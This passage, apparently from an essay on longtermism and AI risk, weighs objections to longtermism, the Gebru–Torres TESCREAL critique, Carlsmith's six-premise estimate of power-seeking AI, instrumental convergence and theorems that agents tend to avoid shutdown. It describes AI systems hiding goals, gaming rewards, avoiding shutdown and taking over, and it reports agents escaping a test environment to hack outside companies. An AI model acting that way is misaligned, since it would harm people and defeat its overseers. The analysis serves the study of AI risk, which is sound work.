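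A donor who wants to avoid fanaticism could ignore every probability below, say, one in a billion. But then a chance slightly above that line might justify enormous sacrifices, while a chance slightly below it would justify none. Or she could set an upper limit on how good the world can be. The value of saving more people would then depend on how close the world already is to the limit, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. It seems absurd that she should have to study ancient Egypt to decide where to give. Wilkinson adds that people who avoid fanaticism must often decline to rank a gamble above a safe option even when they know they would prefer the gamble if they learned more.

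These problems are real, but fanaticism has an equally serious one. If a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however small, the slightest chance of infinite value outweighs every finite benefit, including preventing extinction. MacAskill said in 2018 that people had almost no idea how to handle this.

A critic can also accept expected value in principle but distrust the estimates. *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* follows Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in warning against decisions that rest on one long chain of guesses. Suppose a donor is choosing between malaria prevention in Nigeria and legal scholars drafting a model treaty on space settlement. If she multiplies her guesses together, the number of future lives determines the result, however weak the evidence that any government will read the treaty. Karnofsky would have her weigh several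 considerations separately, including the scholars' track record, so that no single uncertain estimate could decide the question. Similarly, an investor might feel sure that Indian shares will rise and still buy a broad mix, because people who act on such hunches usually do badly. A defender of expected value can correctly answer that a sensible investor already allows for this in her probabilities, but people find that very hard to do properly with numbers as large as those for future lives.

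None of this makes it fanatical to worry about AI. A 10% chance of catastrophe in one's own lifetime is not tiny, and a government that could lower it to 9% would be dealing with a large danger in an ordinary way. One donor's effect, however, may well be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, and replacing their 0.1% risk with Ord's 10% would increase that reduction only to one in ten billion. Someone who ignores chances that small would not give the $100, though she might vote for a government that spent $1 billion on the same work. It is awkward to reject the gift and support the spending, since $1 billion is only ten million gifts of $100.

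### Person-affecting views

Longtermists' estimates of how bad extinction would be depend mostly on people who would never be born if it happened. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more happy people. If everyone alive today chose to have no children and died contentedly in old age, it is hard to name anybody who would be worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore excludes the 10^14 future lives from the AI calculation and counts only the eight billion people now living.

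Parfit's non-identity problem is the classic reply to the person-affecting view. Suppose a country can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. The choice also affects whom people meet and when they have children, so after two centuries nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. People in the depleted country have hard lives that are still worth living, so the policy has made none of them worse off. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no reason to conserve for their sake, which almost nobody can accept.

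A defender can revise the view to compare whoever would exist under each policy. Depletion is then worse, because the people who exist fare worse than those who could have existed instead. She can accept this without thinking that more people would be better. The non-identity problem is a powerful objection to the strict view, but it doesn't show that extinction would be a great loss.

The philosopher John Broome's argument bears more directly on extinction. He compares a world without a certain child, a world where she has a decent life, and a world where she has a wonderful one. If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, both worlds with the child are exactly as good as the world without her, and therefore as good as each other. But the world where her life is wonderful is clearly better. Someone could avoid the contradiction by saying that a world with the child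 and a world without her are not precisely comparable. Many philosophers find this reasonable, but it makes it harder to say how much a government should sacrifice to prevent extinction.

Longtermists often tell people with person-affecting views to worry about value lock-in, since later generations will probably exist either way. This advice fails on the strict view because an AI-backed dictatorship would change who is born just as surely as depletion would, so its subjects in the far future could not complain that they would have been better off without it. Someone who adopts the revised view has a reason to prevent the dictatorship for their sake.

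Person-affecting views thus remove most of the longtermist case for reducing AI risk but leave the case based on people now alive. The strict view also has the small advantage that its holders can disregard most of the effects that cause cluelessness, because nearly everyone in the distant future will owe their existence to things people do now. They lose that advantage if they think, as most people do, that it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable.

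### Tiny chances for many people

Most people wouldn't let one person die to spare any number of others a mild headache, but they might let one die to save a thousand from paralysis. Philosophers call this way of thinking partial aggregation. It holds that smaller claims add up only when each is reasonably strong compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Emma Curran (2025) argues that attempts to prevent a distant catastrophe typically give future people only very weak claims.

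If a $5 bednet protects one child, and bednets save one life for every $4,000 spent, each net lowers its child's risk of death by 1 in 800. By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 gift to AI safety raises each future person's chance of existing by at most one in a trillion. The child's claim is more than a billion times stronger, so on this view it takes priority however many future people there are.

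A critic might object that governments add up tiny chances all the time, and should. A safety rule that spares each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million risk of death will save about 300 lives. If officials could not add up such small claims, they might have to spend the money on curing a single patient instead. Curran's defenders have a good answer, which is that the safety rule will almost certainly save some lives, even though nobody can say whose, whereas the AI gift will almost certainly save nobody, because everyone lives or dies together.

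Curran's argument counts heavily against a small donation justified by future lives, but someone who accepts it could still support a national programme for the sake of people alive today. If the programme cut the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 9%, each living person's chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. That is eight times the benefit to the child who gets a bednet.

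### Risk aversion and the value of survival

In an expected value calculation, a gain and an equally likely loss of the same size cancel out. But cautious people often care more about avoiding the loss. Richard Pettigrew (2024) argues that a longtermist who is cautious in this way might have to prefer extinction to survival, since a long future could go terribly wrong.

Lara Buchak, a philosopher who studies decisions under risk, has developed a way to calculate what a cautious person should prefer. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. One cautious rule is to square the chance, so a 30% chance counts as 9%.

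Suppose extinction is worth 0. If humanity survives, it has a 30% chance of a wonderful future worth 100, a 50% chance of a middling one worth 10, and a 20% chance of a miserable one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 30 + 5 − 20 = 15, so an ordinary longtermist wants humanity to survive. The cautious longtermist starts with the worst outcome, −100, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. The 80% chance of doing at least 110 better adds 0.64 × 110 = 70.4, and the 30% chance of doing a further 90 better adds 0.09 × 90 = 8.1. The total is −21.5, well below the value of extinction. With these numbers, even lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% makes the overall prospect slightly worse, at −21.08 instead of −21.02.

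The result depends heavily on how likely the miserable future is. If the miserable future had a 5% chance and the middling future a 65% chance, survival would score about +7 and the cautious longtermist would want it too. Some readers will see the conclusion as a reason to doubt that anyone should be so cautious on behalf of the whole world. A cautious longtermist also need not hope for extinction if she can make the miserable future less likely.

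Her work on AI risk would then focus less on preventing extinction and more on stopping a dictator or a cruel machine from taking permanent control. But for someone who counts only living people, an AI that killed everybody would be close to the worst possible outcome, so the more cautious she was, the more she would give up to avoid it.

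## The political case against longtermism made by Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres focus mainly on where longtermism came from, who funds it and what people might do in its name, whereas most philosophers who object to it focus on whether it is true. Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it.

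Gebru made the case in a 2023 lecture, "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical all-purpose system that several leading companies say they want to build. She and Torres discussed the case at an online event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and set it out in full in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They claim that longtermism descends from eugenics, that it makes present suffering look negligible and could excuse terrible acts, that it suits billionaires and AI companies, and that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. They also make an engineering argument against building AGI that doesn't depend on these claims.

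### Seven movements under one name

Torres told the Truthdig audience that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. Whenever the draft paper mentioned Bostrom, Torres and Gebru had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a technological "singularity" and had close ties to effective altruists. Other people in the story needed similar explanations, so Torres and Gebru gave seven overlapping movements one name. The dates below come from Globaia's summary of the paper, *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, except for the last, which Torres gave at the event.

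| Movement | Central idea | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transform human bodies and minds | Julian Huxley names it, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and growth can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform the world | An Extropian coins the word, 1991 |
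| Cosmism | Humans and machines should merge, settle space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | The blog LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | The word dates from 2017 |

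Torres describes transhumanism as the backbone of the bundle and longtermism as the "galaxy brain" on top, because it combines themes from the others into one view of what the future should be. Gebru adds that the members go to the same conferences and join one another's movements. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres say that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though many of the people in it subscribe to none of them.

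The bundle includes both accelerationists, who think AGI will probably be safe and want it soon, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it will probably kill everyone. Torres says that both groups hope people will become digital, live forever and colonise space, and that they disagree mainly about how likely disaster is.

That may be a fair description of their hopes, but it makes the label a poor guide to policy. Yudkowsky wants a global ban on superintelligence and accelerationists want no restrictions at all, so calling both TESCREAL doesn't help a government choose between them. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how people talk about AGI, argues more mildly that critics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating their target as more uniform than it is.

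### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. "Positive" eugenics meant encouraging people with supposedly good traits to have more children, and "negative" eugenics meant preventing others from having any. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany modelled its own programme on California's. When the biologist Julian Huxley named transhumanism in 1957, he hoped that control over heredity would let the human species transcend itself. He became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia.

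Gebru and Torres distinguish this first wave from a second, which began when genetic engineering made altering people directly conceivable, instead of controlling who had children. Modern transhumanism developed with the second wave in the late 1980s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and published the paper that defined existential risk in 2002. Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, wanted what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru told Truthdig that she was surprised to find a direct connection between AGI and eugenics because she had expected a subtle, roundabout one.

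Transhumanists answer that enhancement would be a personal choice, which is why philosophers sometimes call their view liberal eugenics. Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice, but did not explain why at the event. The claim needs an argument, because many people think the worst thing about the old eugenics was that officials sterilised people by force.

Even if the whole history is right, it doesn't show that longtermism is false, because an idea's origin does not settle its truth. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* links to an article by Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped statistics, but few people would conclude from that history that statistical methods give wrong answers. Longtermism also has sources outside transhumanism, such as Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, which doesn't involve human enhancement. A person could oppose every form of human enhancement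 and still care whether there will be people in a thousand years.

History does give a reason to look for old assumptions that people still rely on, and the obvious candidate is the importance that many of these communities attach to intelligence. Gebru and Torres, who regard Charles Murray's writing on race and IQ as scientific racism, say that leading figures cite him. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal scoring system that took points away from candidates with an IQ of 100. In *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres (2023) begins the series with an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996, as a 23-year-old student. Even Solana agrees that the email was racist in his polemic against Gebru, *Robots are Racist*, and notes that Bostrom has apologised for it.

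Evidence like this matters for how much influence these people should have over a technology that affects everyone, but not for how likely an AI catastrophe is or how bad it would be. Some insiders accept part of the complaint about influence. In the discussion below *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote that people from one narrow background should not plan the long-term future. He thought such a group would probably miss important values, and that others would have little reason to accept its plans. He also thought Torres's accusations of white supremacy were unfair and made this problem harder to discuss.

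### Present suffering beside 10^58 lives

Torres's second charge starts from Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support 10^58 future people, most of them digital. About 1.3 billion people now live in multidimensional poverty, meaning that they lack several basics such as schooling and clean water, but that number is tiny compared with 10^58. Torres often quotes Bostrom's remark that the worst disasters of the twentieth century, seen from far enough away, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The Meetup announcement for Torres's talk to the Centre for Inquiry Canada calls longtermism implausible and potentially "extremely dangerous if taken seriously by those in power".

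Longtermists complain that Torres quotes selectively, and in some cases they are right. Torres has quoted Bostrom as saying that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk. But Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and he was working out what follows from their view without endorsing it. Torres has also quoted a passage in which Bostrom calls a disaster "a small misstep for mankind" if humanity could recover from it. In the next sentence, Bostrom says that perhaps we should view both such a disaster and extinction as unimaginably bad.

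Haydn Belfield defends longtermism differently in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*. He concedes many of the criticisms of Bostrom, but thinks that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since rebuilt longtermism without the parts Torres dislikes. It no longer depends on total utilitarianism, since Ord also appeals to virtue and to obligations to the past. It doesn't require digital people, because there would be trillions of future people even if humanity never left Earth. It also doesn't require anyone to become posthuman. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity is safe and decides what to do with its future before making any irreversible change. If people then chose to remain human and on Earth, Belfield says, longtermists would not have to count that as a catastrophe.

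The last point is true of Ord's version but not of every newer one. A longtermist who adds up lives would still have to count staying on Earth as an enormous loss, and Greaves and MacAskill's preferred estimate of future lives depends on space settlement, digital minds or both.

Leaving digital people out of the count doesn't remove Torres's worry either. If there will be only 10^14 future lives, the figure for a humanity that stays on Earth, then cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than saving everyone now alive from an early death. Torres told Truthdig that longtermists would call today's harms bad in absolute terms but tiny in relative terms, and on a view that adds up lives, they would be right.

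Longtermists can still deny that they are callous. Everyone who gives to charity leaves some suffering unrelieved, and many longtermists began by giving to the global poor. Belfield says most of them feel the conflict keenly. Like Greaves and MacAskill, they can also deny that people must always do what is best. But they can't say that relieving present suffering would often do more good than improving the long-term future.

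A passage in the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis has caused particular anger. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country might be more important than saving one in a poor country, because of the effects on later generations. Torres took this as support for white supremacy. Beckstead's claim was about indirect effects, such as innovation, and he limited it to cases in which all else is equal. In practice all else is far from equal, because the same money saves many more lives in poor countries, and he gave to global poverty charities while writing the thesis. So it is unfair to say that he wanted donors to prefer the rich. His principle does make the importance of saving someone depend partly on how productive her country is, though people accept something similar when hospitals vaccinate nurses first.

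### Whether longtermism could excuse atrocities

When Gebru asked Torres why they had left longtermism, Torres gave three reasons. They had begun reading scholars who weren't white men, they had studied population ethics and found the arguments weaker than they had hoped, and they had read about utopian movements that became violent. Many of those movements combined a vision of a perfect future with broadly utilitarian reasoning. If the end is utopia, Torres asked, "what means are off the table?"

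In an earlier short book, Torres argued that longtermists would have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons if that prevented extinction. Belfield replies that this is an old objection to any form of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. He adds that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists. Greaves and MacAskill's version of longtermism also rules out serious wrongdoing.

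These replies defend the theory, but Torres is at least as worried about what powerful people would do with it. Someone who believes that trillions of lives depend on her may ignore the philosophers' exceptions. That fear is reasonable, though the evidence for it comes from movements with other doctrines, and the danger isn't limited to longtermists. Globaia notes that Yudkowsky has endorsed military strikes on "rogue" data centres if nothing else would stop AGI. He expects AGI to kill everyone now alive, so he can defend the strikes without counting future people.

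Surveillance is a harder case for longtermists. Bostrom has suggested that if technology ever lets almost anyone destroy civilisation, only intrusive monitoring of everybody could prevent disaster. Torres calls this turnkey totalitarianism. Belfield replies that the danger has so far come from armies and large companies. He expects that to continue, so he thinks watching individuals would achieve too little to justify the drawbacks. But Ord thinks that over this century more of the risk from engineered pandemics comes from small groups than from states. If Ord is right, Belfield's reply is much weaker, and longtermists have to say how much liberty they would give up.

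Torres told Truthdig that they care passionately about later generations, and therefore about climate change and the storage of nuclear waste. But they reject the supposed duty to colonise space and fill it with as many people as possible, a duty they think even moderate longtermists accept. Belfield says longtermists need not accept it. Gebru said that many peoples outside Europe already had traditions of protecting nature for their descendants, so nobody needed longtermism for that.

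### Who pays and who benefits

Gebru calls longtermism a secular religion that suits billionaires well, because they can follow it by using their money and brilliance to save humanity, without giving up their fortunes or treating their workers better. Her example is Elon Musk, one of whose companies faced a large racial discrimination case in California. She says that to a longtermist, such a case is a small concern compared with the fate of the species.

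She also describes a cycle in which each group that said it was protecting the world from AGI funded or founded another company trying to build it. Investors who hoped for AGI or feared it, including Musk and Peter Thiel, funded DeepMind. After Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others were alarmed and founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff thought it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Globaia reports that Anthropic raised $704 million within a year, $500 million (71%) of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist.

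Some of the details need correcting. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Musk signed a public letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development and announced his own company, xAI, the next day. Globaia puts the two events three months apart. Globaia also wrongly lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy as money for xAI. According to its own note, the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI, a much weaker link than funding.

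The main point still holds after these corrections. People who feared AGI helped to create the companies now racing to build it. This history is good evidence that work on AI risk can backfire, but much weaker evidence that anyone believes in AI risk because the belief is convenient. Thorstad makes much the same objection to longtermists' grants, without relying on any claim about eugenics.

The companies also have a simpler motive, which is profit. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a report that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Companies would race to build general systems for that much money even if transhumanism did not exist. Gebru partly agrees, since she told Truthdig that the dangers rest on old ideas such as centralising power and maximising profit. Ideology may explain who started these companies and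 why they talk as they do, but investors have kept funding them because they expect to profit.

Warnings of extinction are also awkward for a company to spread, because they give governments a reason to stop it. Gebru answers that companies prefer general warnings to actual rules. She says that OpenAI's leaders asked the US Congress for regulation and then, when the European Union produced some, suggested that they might have to leave the EU.

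### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gebru wants people to notice concrete harms. Workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and said the work left them mentally scarred. Builders of image generators used a collection of five billion pictures that turned out to include child sexual abuse material. Face recognition has led to false accusations of crime. OpenAI released a tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT and then quietly withdrew it. Gebru has also heard from a student whose essay was falsely identified as machine-written.

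She thinks people who warn of extinction dismiss such things. She says that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. Globaia quotes a similar remark by Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Asked about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Greenburg's *Introduction to Dr. Timnit Gebru*, a student's notes on one of her lectures, records the same complaint about the letter. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres add that a company can call itself a "safety" organisation because it worries about AGI, and so escape blame for the unsafe products it already sells.

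The distraction argument is roughly that attention and money are limited, so talk of extinction leaves less of both for addressing present harms. On this view, people should talk about extinction less because present harms are certain and extinction is speculative.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the step about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned participants much more than extinction did.

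This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary people can worry about only one kind of AI risk at a time. But reading a few headlines is different from living through years of coverage, and most of Gebru's complaint concerns how institutions use their time and money. A legislature has limited time for AI bills, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on rogue AI can't give the same million to people investigating biased hiring software. Time and money could shift away from bias while voters remained just as worried about it, and a survey of attitudes would not detect the shift. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to follow budgets, laws and researchers' careers over several years, and compare places where talk of extinction became common with places where it didn't.

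Work on preventing extinction certainly has funding. DAIR points to a $665 million gift from one cryptocurrency billionaire to the Future of Life Institute. But the gift diverted money from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone there, and a donor who fears extinction might have given it to asteroid research or kept it.

In Gebru's best example of diverted money, investors were influenced by exaggerated claims about what general AI systems could do, not by fear of extinction. Lesan is a small company that makes translation software for Ethiopian languages. Its chief technology officer reported that investors walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large companies' models handle those languages badly. Gebru would say that the hype and the fear reinforce each other, since both present AI as immensely powerful. That is plausible,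 but someone who wanted to protect companies like Lesan should first challenge the exaggerated advertising.

How much distraction is acceptable depends on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a parliament would be sensible to spend some of its time on that risk and less on hiring software. If the chance is one in a billion, almost any time spent on it is a waste. The distraction argument therefore can't show that the risk is small, and anyone who uses it to dismiss AI risk is already assuming that it is.

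The two kinds of work can also overlap. Gebru wants companies to prove where their training data came from, stop exploiting workers and answer to the agencies that regulate other businesses. Someone afraid of AI catastrophe has reasons to want most of this too, because a company that must open its records to inspectors will find it harder to hide a dangerous system.

### A machine with no defined use

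The engineering argument starts from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, requires a computer to match the mental abilities of a smart, well-educated human. In a lecture at Middlebury College, Gebru went through several such definitions to show that the term is not well defined, according to Macalintal's *Learning from Timnit Gebru*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) likewise argues that talk of AGI has mired the field in controversy instead of giving it a shared goal.

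In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres conclude that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers test a product against the job it is supposed to do. A company that makes software for spotting disease in cassava leaves knows the task, the likely users and what counts as failure, so it can collect pictures of healthy and diseased plants, measure how often the software gets them wrong, and tell farmers which crops and conditions it hasn't tried. A system meant to do anything for anyone in any setting has no defined task, users or failures to test against. Gebru and Torres would have people build tools with a clear purpose instead.

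Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022. Meta said it could summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and do much else. Users soon got it to write nonsense that sounded authoritative, including about crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta took the demo down after three days.

A better definition of AGI wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. In December 2025, Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, DAIR's director of research, discussed a new attempt at a definition on their podcast and said it only hid the flaw without fixing it. If everyone accepted Voss's definition, engineers would know what AGI was, but they still couldn't list the uses to test, because a well-educated human can do an unlimited number of things.

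The more serious objection is that people already use general-purpose tools, such as laptops, that nobody has tested for every program they might run. A hospital can test a general model for one job, such as summarising patients' notes, and forbid its use for anything else. Testers can also check for particular dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, without knowing everything else the model might do. These tests are useful, but they can only reveal dangers that somebody thought to look for. That is a serious limitation when millions of people will use a system in ways its makers never imagined, and it is worse if the system can act by itself. Danger can also arise during testing, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies.

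On this point Gebru has a good deal in common with the people she attacks. Solana reports that Gebru ended her lecture by calling AGI inherently unsafe and saying that people should just stop. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to stop, and Ord has called for a moratorium on superintelligence. All four think companies are building systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, and that nobody knows how to show such systems are safe.

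Gebru and Yudkowsky disagree about what would go wrong. Gebru told Truthdig that people should not believe the hype about superintelligence. She is afraid of unreliable products, exploited workers and a few companies with too much power, while Yudkowsky is afraid that the companies will succeed in building superintelligence. It is coherent to describe AGI as both a marketing ploy and too dangerous to build, although Solana thinks otherwise. A company that tries to build a machine for everything and fails can still do a lot of damage if hospitals and courts believe it has succeeded.

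They would also disagree about what to do afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, once someone knows how to make it safe, while Gebru doubts that anyone should want it at all. At Stanford in February 2023, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’*, she asked who would get the utopian life that technology companies promise, and whether people really want one model for everything.

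## Would advanced AI seek power over humanity?

Yudkowsky's prediction and Ord's one-in-ten estimate both depend on whether an advanced AI would try to take over. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, divides this question into six premises so that people who disagree can see exactly which ones they dispute. *Essays on Longtermism* contains a revised version.

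### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. They need not be superintelligent, since they might be poor at many other tasks. Carlsmith estimates the chance that such systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

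| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people will be able to build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people will have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
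| Disempowerment: this will grow until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on forecasts of AI progress. He thinks people will have strong incentives to build such systems because many of the jobs they want AI to do seem to need planning and an understanding of the world. He gives a 20% chance that collections of specialised tools will do most of this work instead. Both premises look more likely now than in 2021. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and companies already train language models to pursue goals over many steps.

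The difficulty of alignment is harder to judge. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power in unintended ways, whatever the situation. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he is much less sure how hard that would be. Developers reward behaviour they can measure, so they don't directly control a system's goals. A system with the goal of gaining power might also hide that goal until it was in use. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot, tests would expose many faults, and companies have good reason to fear lawsuits and public anger.

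A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to respond, which is one reason Carlsmith puts the fourth premise no higher than 65%. He keeps it that high because many companies and countries would have such systems, and the careful ones would feel pressure to keep up with those that carelessly took risks.

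To take control of the world, an AI system would probably need computing power, money, and people or machines to act for it, and it would have to acquire them without being noticed. A serious incident might lead governments to ban whole classes of AI system, much as accidents helped turn some countries away from nuclear power. But a crisis could develop faster than governments could act. Safe systems might also cost more or work less well than unsafe ones, so cautious companies could fall behind. And a system could behave well long after its release, until it had an opportunity to take control.

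### How the total changes

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without updating the figures for each premise. He calls the numbers unstable and says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Whether or not the numbers can be trusted, they help identify which disagreements matter.

| Change to the 2021 figures | Total |
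|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Possibility and incentives both become certain | 9.9% |
| Alignment difficulty doubles to 80% | 10.3% |
| Alignment difficulty and disempowerment both double to 80% | 21% |
| Disempowerment falls to 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe falls to 50% | 2.7% |

Someone who now considers the first two premises certain gets a total of about 10%, even if they are no more worried than before about what the systems would do. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

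Carlsmith and Ord disagree mainly about what happens once such systems are possible. The probabilities Carlsmith gives his last five premises multiply to about 8%, whereas Ord gave a 20% chance that humanity would lose control if people built something more intelligent than themselves. The comparison is rough because the two describe different systems and Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. He would add a percentage point or two for kinds of power-seeking that don't fit his premises, and he leaves out the risk from dictators who use obedient AI.

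### From useful to catastrophic

An AI wouldn't have to hate people to seek power over them. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some aims would help an agent achieve almost any goal in almost any situation, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them, a claim known as instrumental convergence. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gaining resources and becoming more capable. A system trying to cure cancer and a system trying to win at chess would both fail if somebody switched them off, and both could use more computers.

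Bostrom's claim moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs to go further still. It has three steps:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently and catastrophically lose power.

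Thorstad accepts that power is useful. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people would rob a bank, and far fewer want to rule the world. So even if an AI would find power useful, one still has to show that it would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the loss of humanity's future to gain that power.

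People who expect advanced AI to seek power usually argue that training can give a system the wrong goals. Researchers once rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue but points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems. He also thinks most misalignment would be minor. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but wouldn't threaten civilisation.

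The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a worse mistake, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had only that goal, then put the plan to it. GPT-4o rejected the plan and replied that the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad argues that an AI that understands what people mean is much less likely to follow a badly worded instruction in a way that causes terrible harm.

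Carlsmith can answer the demand for a claim about a *wide range* of agents by pointing out that his fourth premise requires only that some of the systems in use seek power. If companies release hundreds of different systems, most could be too scrupulous to seek power and a few could still be dangerous. But this reply makes the fifth premise harder to defend, because the scrupulous systems could help people stop the others.

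Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI will seek catastrophic amounts of power, and that a danger that gets so much government attention needs a correspondingly strong argument. He also doesn't claim to have shown that AI won't seek such power. His demand for a strong argument is fair when someone claims that catastrophe is likely, but less so when someone thinks the chance is 1% and wants governments to reduce it. Even with disempowerment at 5%, the total is 0.6%, about six times Ord's figure for nuclear war over a whole century.

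### The theorem about shutdown

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies simple agents that move between positions and receive a fixed reward in each. In a small example, the agent makes an irreversible choice to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. The right-hand room has two positions where the agent can stay indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two positions, but the agent can stay in only one of them.

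The agent has four places where it could settle for good, and shutdown is one of them. Suppose we assign four different rewards to these places in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orderings, so a patient agent that maximizes its average reward will avoid shutdown in at least three-quarters of them.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. If the futures open after one choice include a copy of those open after another, then across all the ways to shuffle the rewards, the first choice is better at least as often as the second. In a toy example of this kind, the result guarantees that avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the possible rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raise that minimum to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one in a million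 ways of assigning rewards would make dying immediately the best choice.

The proof gives "power" a technical meaning. The power of a position s is

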